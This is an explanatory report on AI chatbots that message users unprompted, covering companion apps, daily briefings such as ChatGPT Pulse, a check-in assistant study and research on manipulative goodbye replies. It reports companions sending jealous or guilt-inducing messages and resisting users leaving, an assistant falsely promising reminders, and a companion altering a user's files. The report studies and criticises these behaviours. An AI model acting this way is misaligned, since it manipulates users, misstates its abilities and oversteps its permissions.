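By October, AI characters on Instagram were sometimes messaging users unprompted "throughout the day", according to a New York Times article that appeared in the Oman Observer as *Instagram unveils parental control for AI chatbots*. The article does not connect these messages to Project Omni or mention any limits. Several messages in a day would fit TechCrunch's version of the rule only if the user had replied in between or had chatted with several characters. The article also notes that the characters' chats appear in the same part of Instagram as messages from people, so a chatbot's greeting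 may be listed next to a friend's.

Meta has since narrowed access to the characters. In January 2026, it paused teenagers' use of them worldwide, intending to build a version for teenagers later (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, under-18s can use only the general assistant, Meta AI. On 10 August 2026, Meta updated its original AI Studio announcement to say that people can no longer create or edit characters, but that existing characters and chats remain active and are being moved to newer model infrastructure.

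The update does not mention follow-up messages. Most likely, Meta launched the feature in some form during 2025 and the characters that can use it are still running, for adults only. Only Meta or a test on live accounts could establish whether the July 2025 limits still apply after the move to new infrastructure.

### Greetings from Replika and other companions

Meta was following smaller companies. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known companion apps, already let their chatbots start conversations and ask questions, according to BusinessGhana. Nomi and Kindroid offer similar messages that users can control.

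The researcher Claire Boine has described receiving an "I miss you" message from Replika within minutes of installing the app. She had almost no history with it by then, so the message carried no information about their relationship, and a developer could have written it before she opened the app. A greeting that mentions a detail from last week's chat at least shows that the system has stored something about the user.

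One former Replika user received nearly the same message after several years away. She had decided to delete the app once her exams were over, and later logged back in to look through her chats for a research interview. Her companion greeted her with "oh, it's been so long. I've missed you." It is unclear from her account whether the greeting was waiting when she opened the app, which would make it outreach, or was a reply to something she had typed.

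Character.AI announced in early December 2026 that a buyer had won its platform at a bankruptcy auction, subject to court approval. A new owner could keep, expand or end its characters' unprompted messages.

Single anecdotes also give no idea of volume. A later section covers how many notifications another companion app, Linky, sends.

### Notifications that express jealousy or need

The former Replika user was one of 16 young adults whom Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of romantic relationships with AI companions. Each interview lasted about an hour, and 13 participants also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Ten were still in the relationship and six had ended it. The participants came from seven countries and used products including Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, as well as general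 assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Most of the behavior the researchers found occurred during conversations, when companions kept asking follow-up questions or resisted a breakup. Two participants, however, described receiving messages when they had not just written to their companion. A later section compares tactics used within conversations, including manipulation at goodbyes, with unprompted messages.

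A 21-year-old woman had a companion on Character.AI whose replies turned jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend. She began calling him "my boy best friend", which drew slightly better replies. When she later travelled to his city, the companion sent her notifications, including "Hey, where are you?", a question about why she was with a person instead of with the companion, and "I could be better." She called this a "very masculine, protective response" and said she wasn't a big fan of it.

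These messages would have broken several rules in Alignerr's guidelines. They aren't positive, and they compete with a person who was probably in the same room. But she was still in the relationship when the researchers interviewed her, and she also told them that the companion wrote to her "knowing the context of my life". A companion can use that stored context to write jealous messages as well as greetings that feel personal.

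It's unclear from her account why the app sent these texts. A timer may have prompted the model to write, and it may have continued the jealous tone of the earlier chat. Users write many of Character.AI's personas, so the character's description may also have called for possessiveness. Another participant encountered a similar problem when her companion, which someone had based on a mentally ill character from a book, began to criticise her clothes. In either case, a developer could check a notification's text separately from the persona, because a user who enjoys a jealous character in a story hasn't necessarily agreed to receive jealous push notifications during a weekend away.

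She was also one of the three participants who shared no chat excerpts. The wording of the notifications is what she recalled in an interview, and the researchers had no screenshot to check it against.

The other participant, a 20-year-old woman, used the Chinese app Maoxiang. Her companion sometimes sent her a few unprompted messages, and she suspected that this was partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". In the same answer, she also explained the messages from the companion's point of view, saying that its sense of time depends almost entirely on its conversations with the user and that it can only feel "alive" while they talk. She said that a companion that has become emotionally invested may therefore fear being ignored more than the user does.

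She recognized the commercial motive but still had reasons to see the companion as needy. In their chats, it kept asking whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. After those conversations, even a neutral, unprompted "Good morning" could feel to her like a request for reassurance, so a coder who sees only the notification would miss much of the pressure.

Chen and Hiniker classify such behaviour as a relationship-based deceptive pattern. Deceptive patterns, or dark patterns, are designs that steer users towards choices that benefit the designer and leave users worse off. Relationship-based ones exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Whether a notification fits this definition depends on whose interests it serves. The interviews don't establish this for Maoxiang, because they contain no information about how the company decides to send its messages.

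The study also doesn't show how common jealous notifications are. Even in a random sample, one case among 16 people would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%, at the 95% confidence level. This sample was far from random, because the researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people because they had posted publicly about their companions. The interviews also covered the relationship as a whole, so other participants may have received many notifications without thinking to mention them.

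### Users who built the timer themselves

The Maoxiang user could only guess what caused her companion's messages. In the second half of their study of companions' code, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who knew much more, because they had added memory, scheduled wake-ups or tools to general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT. All were women aged 19 to 37, and six had no programming experience before they began. Their relationships with their companions had lasted between three months and two years.

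One user had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, but she never asked her companion to look into it. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website, which she took as an effort to find out what had drawn her there. She was "really moved" because she felt that something that had "gathered dust" mattered so much to the companion.

The interviewers asked whether her feelings would change if she knew that a program or a preset rule had triggered the behaviour. She said they wouldn't. In her view, "waking him up was programmed", but what the companion did next was "something he decided at that moment".

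This is largely accurate as a description of the software. Her timer set when the model would run but not what it would do, as the researchers also found in the open-source projects. The school was not named in the code. But the model's open choice does not show that the companion cares about her regrets. A model given a record of past conversations and an invitation to do something is likely to pick up a personal detail from that record, whether or not it has any concern for the person.

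Other participants also separated what they knew from what they felt. One, who had set up a system that passed observations to her companion, said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that the companion felt more like a being with a soul. Another valued her companion's independent personality while accepting that it might be a simulation.

These women would learn nothing new from an "automated message" label under a greeting, and the researchers make a similar point about laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It might be more useful to explain what triggered the message and how to stop the next one. However, the researchers recruited only people who had kept up a relationship, and anyone whose feelings faded once they understood the timer would have had little reason to keep building. The interviews show that people can know how the messages work and still feel attached,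 but not how often that knowledge weakens attachment in others.

Some builders also changed the rules their companions ran under. One deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, after the companion described it as too controlling. If the prompt contained limits on contact, she may have deleted those too. Another gave her companion read-only access to files after it altered some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. The interviewers did not check these setups, so the details come from the women's own descriptions.

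### The case for relational outreach

The builders are the best evidence that some people want a companion to write first. They spent hours making it possible, and the woman with the school search put up with recurring bugs in her scheduled wake-ups. The bugs affected her mood a little but not, she said, the relationship. People who switch on proactive messages in Nomi make the same choice with less effort. A ban on greetings that have no practical purpose would take away something these users deliberately set up.

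Supporters can also appeal to continuity. In most friendships both people sometimes get in touch first, but a companion that only replies leaves the user to start every conversation. People also value being remembered. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that her companion cared about her when it suddenly brought up a small detail from days before. That happened within a chat, but an unprompted message could have the same effect.

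Companies and journalists most often cite loneliness as the reason for these messages. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a 2025 podcast that "people just don't have as much connection as they want", but TechCentral.ie reports that Meta did not design its follow-ups as a remedy for loneliness. The research is mixed. Chen and Hiniker cite work in which AI companions reduced loneliness, but also a randomised trial in which investing in a companion drew time and energy away from some groups' relationships with people.

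Neither result isolates the effect of the companion writing first. The Maoxiang user felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of where she was. It replied with a restaurant tip and an invented story about a business trip, and for that moment she no longer felt alone. But she had started the exchange, so her example supports the value of good replies. Any benefit specific to unprompted messages would have to go to lonely people who don't write, and neither set of interviews was designed to find them.

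### The case against

The main objection is that the messages may serve the company's interests rather than the user's. A company may gain a subscription or an advertising view when someone opens its app, while a friend who writes first has no such stake. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that picked fights with her and blocked her. Reconciling with it used up her daily allowance of free messages, and she had to pay for more. An app that limits free messages in this way earns money from emotional conversations, and a notification is an easy way to start one.

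Dating services provide a precedent. Chen and Hiniker recall that some sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, and that Match Group, which used the practice, became subject to an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. An investigator could check whether a real person had shown interest. "I miss you" from a chatbot is harder to challenge, because it doesn't refer to another person whose interest can be verified, and the company can always present the sentence as part of the character.

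Relational messages are also hard to refuse. Feng and colleagues argued this from the systems' design, and the interviews add some support. The Maoxiang user felt responsible for a companion that might suffer if she ignored it, and the woman who planned to delete Replika hesitated after a farewell conversation that made her "second-guess everything". These cases suggest that the people most attached to a companion would find its messages hardest to ignore, and a system that learns from responses would count those messages as its most successful.

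Unlike a manipulative reply, a notification can reach someone who is not already in the chat. The Character.AI user received the notifications expressing jealousy while she was visiting her boyfriend.

Much of the disagreement disappears when different kinds of message are considered separately. The strongest examples in favour involve people who asked for contact and received messages related to their own lives, while the strongest against involve a company's app whose chatbot claims to be hurt or in need. Meta's film character falls in between. Its message is cheerful and subject to a cap, but nobody requested it and it was meant to retain users.

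Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion should match the user's level of intimacy rather than keep raising it, and should accept the end of a relationship gracefully. These recommendations would rule out the worst unprompted messages but still allow others. If the first were applied to unprompted messages, a companion would send them about as often as the user starts a conversation, and less often when the user draws back.

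A harder case is the user who turns on greetings in the first week and wants to stop them six months later, after becoming attached to the companion. The user consented when refusing would have been easy, but turning the messages off may now feel like rejecting the companion. The off switch should therefore be in the app's or phone's settings, where the user can reach it without explaining anything to the companion. The companion should never mention that the user turned the messages off.

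## Daily briefings from assistants

A daily briefing is easier to judge than a companion's greeting because the reader can check whether it was useful. But a briefing that arrives every morning has to contain something even when little has happened. OpenAI let ChatGPT Pulse, which ran from September 2025 until mid-2026, choose most of the content of its briefings. The company then replaced Pulse with briefings that users have to request.

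### How ChatGPT Pulse made its morning cards

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a preview of Pulse for mobile users on the Pro plan, under the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". The announcement and a later help page describe Pulse as running on a daily cycle.

1. During the day, the user could tap "curate" and ask for particular topics, such as a Friday roundup of local events. OpenAI aimed to include requests made before 10 p.m. in the next morning's edition.
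2. Overnight, ChatGPT searched the user's stored memories, past chats and earlier feedback for subjects likely to matter, then researched them. It also drew on news and trends, and on Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had allowed it.
3. Safety checks removed topics that would violate OpenAI's policies.
4. In the morning, the results appeared as illustrated cards. Users would receive five to ten a day, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025).
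5. The user could skim the cards, open one for more detail, ask a follow-up question or rate it with a thumbs up or down.
6. OpenAI deleted the cards after a day, except those the user had saved as a chat or asked about.

For example, someone who had once asked how to improve an urban garden might get new tips as the season changed. If ChatGPT remembered that they loved tomatoes, it might also research the best variety for their space, guessing that they would want to plant some.

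Pulse ran on a schedule, and OpenAI promised updates "once a day, every day". It therefore had to find the best available topics each night, even if they were weak. An expected-value rule of the kind Horvitz proposed would sometimes send nothing.

### What was on by default

Pulse worked only if the user had turned on both kinds of ChatGPT memory, saved facts and reference to past chats. OpenAI's instructions include steps for turning Pulse off but none for turning it on, so Pro users with memory enabled probably received it automatically.

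Gmail and Calendar were off by default. To include either one, the user had to connect it and switch on "Allow proactive activity" in its settings. ChatGPT could then read it in the background, and might draft a meeting agenda or suggest restaurants for an upcoming trip.

To disable Pulse, users had to turn off "Reference memories in Suggestions", a setting whose label doesn't mention Pulse. Another switch, "Show Pulse in new chats", only hid the cards from the main window and left them available in the sidebar.

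OpenAI did not train its models on content from Gmail and Calendar. However, saving a card added it to the user's conversation history, which OpenAI could use for training if the user had left on the setting "Improve the model for everyone".

### "Not to keep you scrolling"

OpenAI described Pulse as "Meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling", and much of the design fits that description. Pulse ended after a handful of cards with the message "That's all for today", unlike a social media feed, which has no last item. The cards expired, so users who ignored Pulse for a week did not return to a backlog. Users could also request topics, reject them and delete their feedback history.

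These features limit how long a visit lasts, but a daily briefing mostly affects how often people visit. A person who reads the cards for four minutes each morning never scrolls for long, yet opens ChatGPT about 30 times a month, perhaps on many days when they have no question. That habit is a success when measured by daily active users, which Duolingo counted when it tested its reminders, even if the cards are mediocre.

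The closing screen also gave people a reason to return. In OpenAI's example, the words "That's all for today" are followed by a preview of tomorrow's topics, including travel ideas and the latest sci-fi novels, above a button labelled "Curate for tomorrow". Expiry can have a similar effect, because people have to open a card before it disappears that night. People could also ask follow-up questions about every card, so reading one could turn into a longer chat. Bloomberg described the cards as "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation" with the chatbot.

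The same features can serve the user, though. A preview lets people correct tomorrow's topics before ChatGPT researches them overnight, and a follow-up question may make a card useful. One student who tested Pulse had been planning his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. A card suggested matching his breaks to the dates when train tickets went on sale, which he said he would never have thought to look up.

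His example shows that Pulse could help, but OpenAI chose it from the students' favourites. A fairer test of the slogan would compare similar people with and without Pulse, measuring their time in ChatGPT and whether they thought weeks later that it was well spent.

### Why OpenAI retired it

OpenAI announced the end of Pulse on 17 June 2026, when it launched a new page for managing scheduled tasks, as Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reports. Pulse was still a preview for Pro users, who kept access for another 14 days. OpenAI had hoped to offer it to everyone.

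In its retirement notice, OpenAI says it learned that proactive features work best when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". It also reports "strong engagement with tasks" after adding them to the part of the app where Pulse appeared.

The first reason fits what OpenAI had noticed before launch, that many of the students who tested Pulse began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. The second reason is harder to interpret, because engagement measures use, and OpenAI published no figures. People may have used tasks heavily because they were helpful, or because a task keeps sending results once it is created. Cost may have mattered too, since Pulse researched topics overnight for people who might not read the results, but that is speculation.

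### What changes when the user has to ask

OpenAI tells former Pulse users to ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. The morning digest covers their recurring interests and practical matters such as bills, travel and appointments. Its content could be almost the same as Pulse's, but ChatGPT now sends it because the user has made a standing request.

The most obvious difference is that someone who never asks gets no briefing, apart from the weekly finances update mentioned earlier.

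Users can also inspect what they requested, since each task has a title, a schedule and written instructions that they can edit. If a briefing keeps mentioning house prices, the user can check whether the instructions call for it and delete the line. With Pulse, the user could ask for fewer such cards but could not inspect the rule OpenAI's system used to select them.

Tasks can end in ways that Pulse did not. ChatGPT may pause an inactive task, and deleting a task's chat also pauses it. A monitoring task, which notifies the user when it finds a change, can stop when it meets a preset condition. Unlike a daily briefing, it can also run without sending anything.

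But having users request briefings, instead of sending them by default, does not necessarily reduce the number of messages. Pulse produced one set of cards a day. OpenAI's current limits allow a Pro user 15 active tasks, which would run 360 times a day if all were hourly. Tasks that respond to events, such as a new email, can run up to 720 times a day across one account. These limits apply to runs rather than notifications, and few people will approach them. Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day.

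Requests also go out of date. Someone who asks in March for daily marathon advice may still be receiving it in June, a month after the race. The messages are still formally authorised, but the user would no longer ask for them. A designer could give each recurring task an end date by default, or have the assistant ask after a month whether to continue.

A broad request such as "tell me anything useful" still lets the model choose the subjects, much as Pulse did. An outside reviewer judging a message should therefore compare it with the wording of the request, not just check that a request exists.

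### How the main rivals work in late 2026

Google's Daily Brief is the most similar product to Pulse still in operation. It launched in May 2026, a month before OpenAI announced Pulse's retirement. Google described it as "designed to be your first stop every day", openly presenting it as a daily habit, which OpenAI's slogan for Pulse did not do.

Gemini's Daily Brief opens with a "Top of mind" section of urgent items. Li (2026), in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, lists two more sections, "FYI" for other dated items and "Looking ahead" for long-term goals. Users can turn off the morning notification separately from the brief. They can't choose when Gemini prepares the brief, according to Google's *Daily Brief* product page.

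Google's descriptions differ on whether users have to ask for the morning brief. According to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026), Gemini starts work "once you opt in", and Droid Life likewise described a switch that users turn on. But Google's help page describes the brief as "designed to work automatically if you're eligible". Eligible users must have connected Gmail and other Google Workspace apps to Gemini and turned on its memory. The most likely explanation is that connecting the apps counts as opting in. If so, someone who connected Gmail only to search old messages could start receiving a morning brief without asking for one.

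Google also lets users request briefings through Gemini's Tasks feature. The feature became free in 190 countries and territories in December 2026, but not in the UK or the European Economic Area. unwire.hk's *Google Gemini「任務」免費擴至 190 個國家及地區* (2026) reports that free users can have ten scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day at an approximate time. Subscribers to the two most expensive plans can have 50 and choose exact times.

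Samsung's Now Brief has morning, afternoon and evening editions, and users can choose categories such as travel, news, and health and wellness. If the phone has no sleep data, the brief may appear at about 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., the default times for waking and going to bed, according to Samsung's *How to set up and use Now brief*. Someone who works nights and doesn't track their sleep could therefore get the morning brief as they go to bed.

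Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, mostly responds to requests. Amazon's *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?* describes a news briefing that plays when the user asks for it. However, Amazon's *How to Personalize Your Daily Briefing with Alexa+* explains how to pause a "Morning Briefing", which suggests that one version can play on a schedule. Alexa can also send unprompted suggestions, called Hunches, to the user's phone. *Turn Mobile Notifications for Hunches On or Off* describes a separate switch for these, so pausing the briefing may not stop every message from Alexa.

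Anthropic's briefings run only on standing requests. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, the user describes a task, and Claude proposes a name, schedule and instructions. In the newest version of the app, the task doesn't run until the user clicks "Schedule". A sample briefing from Anthropic is a work report, with little resembling Pulse's dinner ideas. It reports a 23% rise in support tickets over three days and lists the Slack threads where colleagues need an answer.

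Meta (2026) introduced a briefing for its assistant, Meta AI, in July. It summarises the user's calendar at their preferred time and points out changes or double bookings. Users set up a task once and Meta AI keeps repeating it, so this briefing too appears to be something the user requests.

The table compares the six products, based on the companies' own pages.

| Product | Trigger | Data used | Default | Frequency | How to stop it |
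|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A time, a change or an app event chosen by the user | Past chats and connected apps | Off until the user creates a task, except for some finance updates | Daily at most on free plans, hourly on eligible paid plans, more often for events | Pause or delete the task |
| Gemini Daily Brief | Morning | Gmail, Calendar and Gemini chats | Automatic for eligible users, though Google's launch post describes an opt-in | Once a day | Turn off "Daily brief" under "Personal Intelligence" |
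| Samsung Now Brief | Time of day, with sleep data if available | Selected phone apps and optional partner apps | Appears after set-up | Morning, afternoon and evening | Remove categories in the settings |
| Alexa+ briefing | Usually the user's question | Licensed news articles and the user's interests | Waits for a question, apart from any Morning Briefing | Whenever the user asks | Ask Alexa to pause or stop the Morning Briefing |
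| Claude Cowork scheduled tasks | A schedule chosen by the user | Connected tools, files and the web | Off until the user creates a task | Hourly, daily, on weekdays or weekly | Pause or delete the task |
| Meta AI briefing | The user's preferred time | Calendar | Apparently off until the user sets it up | Daily | No steps in Meta's launch post |

Google's and Samsung's briefings are the most relevant to research on unrequested messages, because the system chooses the items without an instruction from the user. Researchers should also record each test account's settings. Of two people with the same version of Gemini, one could get a brief every morning and the other none, depending on whether they connected Gmail months earlier.

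### Finished projects and ignored emails

OpenAI warned at launch that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already completed. This error is hard to avoid. People often tell an assistant about their plans but have little reason to report finishing them, so the stored chats rarely show that a project is done.

Emails cause a similar problem, because an email the user forgot looks much like one they chose to ignore. In Android Authority's *I wanted Gemini Daily Brief to be great*, a reviewer who used Gemini's Daily Brief for a few days soon after its launch says it kept reminding him of messages he had deliberately ignored, such as requests to review account sign-ins. It also urged him two days in a row to explore the features of a phone he was testing, and repeatedly suggested that he use Google's Gemini tools more.

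Those last suggestions are closer to advertising than to help, even though the briefing itself is sent for a task-related reason. They serve Google's interests whether or not the user needs the tools. Since one briefing can contain both a tax deadline and a promotion, a reviewer should classify each item separately.

The review covers one person's inbox, and Google has worked on the feature since. The reviewer preferred Samsung's Now Brief because he found its layout clearer, although it gave him little beyond the weather and a depressing news story about a murder in Texas. He also missed Google's Daily Hub, which had shown that his bowling league was about to start. Google had withdrawn that briefing soon after launching it on the Pixel 10. His complaint was therefore not about personal briefings in general, and he still liked the example from Google's keynote of a reminder to return a purchase.

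Google lets users mark an item as complete or dismiss it, and Gemini uses both actions to adjust later briefs. This helps, but users have to maintain a list they did not write. A briefing could instead drop any topic with no new message, date or question for two weeks. Users would then occasionally miss a useful reminder, and designers would have to decide whether that is worse than a month of stale reminders.

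### Private subjects on a lock screen

Even an accurate briefing can be seen by the wrong person. Samsung shows Now Brief on the lock screen, and the optional setting "Expand Now brief without unlocking" lets anyone holding the phone open the full version. If the user has included health or calendar items, a colleague who picks up the phone might see a clinic appointment.

Google may face the same problem. Android Authority's *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026) mentions evidence that Google might bring its briefings to Android lock screens. Gemini's brief draws on Gmail and past chats, which are often more private than a weather and travel summary.

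Safety checks like the ones in Pulse would not solve this, because they screen for harmful content that violates a company's policies. A reminder about a fertility test or a debt violates none of those policies, but it can be harmful depending on who sees it.

Even a short summary can reveal too much. An image in OpenAI's launch post shows the line "London travel tips, and a few new trail run ideas" introducing the day's cards. If a user had asked ChatGPT about divorce, a similar line could mention it. It is safer for the notification to say "Your briefing is ready" and show the subjects only after the user unlocks the phone. This is slightly less convenient, but the user has to unlock the phone to read the briefing anyway.

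### A study of an assistant that checked in twice a day

Some assistants send questions that call for an answer instead of briefings that only need to be read. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to one such assistant. In October 2024, they gave 12 graduate students a chatbot called PITCH for two weeks. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and messaged the students in Slack at times they had chosen. In the morning it asked about their plans, and in the evening it asked how those plans had gone.

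Each student used two versions of PITCH for a week each, in random order. One version kept the same general goal every day, while the other rotated among specific goals such as mindfulness or concentrated work. The researchers coded what the students did in 336 conversations, which contained 1,423 messages from students and 1,758 from PITCH.

The students had set the times themselves, yet 109 of the conversations, or 32.4%, ended with a student leaving a message unanswered. That is a high share for people who had said they were interested in such an assistant and received $50 for taking part, and it suggests that people don't welcome every message they have arranged to receive.

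The next table shows how often the students took up, refused or ignored what PITCH wrote. Each figure is the average share of a conversation's turns that received the label.

| Response | Rotating goals | Fixed goal | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took up a suggestion | 10.5% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Refused | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Did not respond | 23.2% | 24.8% | 24.0% |

Many of PITCH's messages contained no suggestion to accept, so the 8.6% is not an acceptance rate. The comparison between versions is more informative. Rotating the goals increased acceptances and tripled refusals, probably because specific suggestions gave the students more to agree or disagree with. Rotation made little difference to how often they failed to respond. A designer who counted only accepted suggestions would choose the rotating version without noticing the increase in refusals.

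The students also stopped answering far more often than they refused, though 11 of the 12 refused something at least once. When they refused, they often gave a reason, such as a class or a deadline. A system that learns only from explicit refusals would therefore miss most of the occasions when people didn't want to continue.

Some refusals came after PITCH pushed its goal too hard. One morning, when the goal was to set aside time for focused work, a student replied that they had a migraine. PITCH expressed sympathy and suggested a later session. It then asked for one or two hours "immediately after you feel better" and tried to set a time after class, and the student wrote "No thanks". Another student said in the evening that coursework was torturing them, and PITCH asked whether they had finished tasks 5, 6 and 7.

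In both cases, the message arrived at the agreed time and for a clear task-related reason. The problem was that the model kept following its instructions after the user's situation had changed. Abbas and colleagues suggest adding a separate component that watches for resistance and switches the assistant to another goal. A simpler rule would be to drop the day's goal as soon as the user mentions being ill or overwhelmed.

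The check-ins also had a social effect. Five students sent PITCH updates it had not asked for, including "Finished 1.2.4, having lunch now", which gave the paper its title. The researchers take this as a sign that the students felt accountable to the chatbot. If they are right, even an assistant that writes only about tasks can create some of the obligation that companion users described. That obligation may help users meet a deadline, but it could also make the messages harder to turn off.

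PITCH failed in the opposite way by promising messages it could not send. When a student who had agreed to stretch at 2 p.m. asked for a reminder, PITCH replied, "Sure, I'll remind you," though it had no way to do so. On another occasion it correctly said that it couldn't send reminders. Four of the 12 students encountered this kind of mismatch between PITCH's claims and its abilities. A false promise can do more harm than an unwanted briefing, which wastes only a moment, because a person who relies on the promise may miss an appointment.

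The study does not show how a wider public would respond. All but one of the participants studied computer science, two weeks is too short to see the novelty wear off, and this analysis did not measure whether the students got more done. People who receive check-ins by default might well ignore more of them than these volunteers did.

PITCH also caused some of the silence by answering every message it received. When one student wrote "Bye", it replied with good wishes, and when she wrote "Bye" again, it said goodbye again and offered more help. The only way to end the exchange was to stop replying. The researchers warn that this could teach people to ignore the assistant altogether, even on a morning when its message matters.

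## How outreach differs from tactics used inside a conversation

PITCH drew out a student's goodbye because it answered every message it received. Some companion chatbots instead draw out goodbyes with guilt, curiosity or pressure. These replies are the best-studied in-conversation retention tactic, meaning something a chatbot says during a chat to keep it going. A guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye may use the same words as a guilt-inducing notification, but the notification arrives unprompted, so a test that catches one can miss the other.

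### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied goodbyes for a 2025 working paper. Between 11% and 20% of users explicitly said goodbye, depending on the data set, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company can detect that they are about to leave, and the chatbot can still respond before they go.

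The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They held 200 short conversations on each, sent a goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply. The paper calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", although only the apps' replies were real.

Five of the apps gave manipulative replies in 37% of cases on average, according to the latest version of the paper. An earlier version put the figure at 43%. The 37% average excludes Flourish, a mental wellness app that gave no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31%. Rates among the five apps ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, so manipulative replies are not inevitable in companion chatbots.

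Two experiments measured the effects of these replies. In one, 1,161 paid participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In the other, 1,137 US adults read one such reply from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

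| Reply to the goodbye | What the chatbot says | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wishes the user well or simply ends the chat | None | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
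| Pressure to respond | Complains that the user hasn't answered it | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics.

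The paper's best-known result is that the fear-of-missing-out reply increased messages after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because people who received the neutral reply sent almost nothing. The tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds to the conversation.

Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% of people answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Angry participants tended to write more without staying longer, probably because they were correcting the chatbot.

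Participants in the second experiment rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but only three made people more inclined to leave the app. Fear of missing out, the tactic that held people longest, was not one of the three. Because it provoked little backlash, a company that monitors only complaints could easily overlook it. Recognising the tactic may offer some protection, since *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive a manipulative intent.

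A third experiment found that fear of missing out worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Both chats were short compared with a year-long companion relationship, in which guilt might matter more. The experiments also ended with the session, so they did not measure whether people came back the next day, which is the aim of most outreach.

### The two compared point by point

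| | In-conversation retention tactic | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user present? | Yes, with the chat open | Usually not |
| Who starts? | The user, by writing something | A timer, an event or a model's decision |
| What does it prolong? | The current session | The habit of returning |
| What decides? | Mostly the model, guided by its training and instructions | A trigger and a gate, then a model or a template |
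| What permission does it need? | None beyond use of the app | The phone's permission for notifications, but none for a message left in the chat |
| How can the user refuse? | By closing the app | By changing a setting, or by ignoring each message |
| What evidence remains? | The chat history | Sometimes only a notification, which disappears when the user dismisses it |

A tactic used inside a conversation depends mostly on its wording, because the user is already present. Outreach can cause problems even when the wording is harmless, for example by waking someone at night, so a reviewer has to record the time and number of messages as well as their text.

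Keeping a user in a conversation can also conflict with bringing the user back later. A chatbot that tries to stop a user from leaving may prolong the conversation briefly but lose the customer, while a gracious goodbye may make a return visit more likely. Companies can also encourage users to return regularly without sending a message. Replika rewards users who log in on consecutive days, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. Showing this "streak" inside the app is neither an in-conversation tactic nor outreach, but a notification warning that the streak is about to end would be outreach.

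An unprompted message can reveal more about a company's intentions than a reply inside a conversation. Joshi and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a manipulative reply without any designer having meant to deceive. A reply that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye may therefore be an accident of training, although a company that knows about it and leaves it in place is still responsible. Unless a bug causes it, outreach requires someone to build a timer or other trigger and connect it to a delivery channel, so the company has chosen to be able to send notifications even if it didn't intend their wording.

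Some goodbye tactics, however, are built into the app's interface. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that when a user tries to leave the companion app Cute AI, it asks them to stay and offers two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Retraining the model to accept goodbyes would not change those buttons.

Refusing is easier inside a conversation because the user can leave by closing the app, whatever the chatbot's last message said. A user who ignores a notification may get another one the next day.

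Researchers know more about goodbyes than about outreach partly because the evidence is easier to collect. Users can screenshot an old reply from their chat history months later, and researchers can repeat a goodbye hundreds of times in a few days. Observing 200 separate three-day absences on a single account would take 600 days. Researchers can run many accounts at once, but the first result still takes three days.

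### Why the 14-fold figure doesn't apply to notifications

The causes of the extra messages suggest that a guilt-inducing notification is less effective at bringing people back than a guilt-inducing goodbye is at keeping them in a conversation. Angry participants had a text box in front of them and used it to object. Someone who receives an irritating notification can dismiss it or turn notifications off, neither of which increases use of the app.

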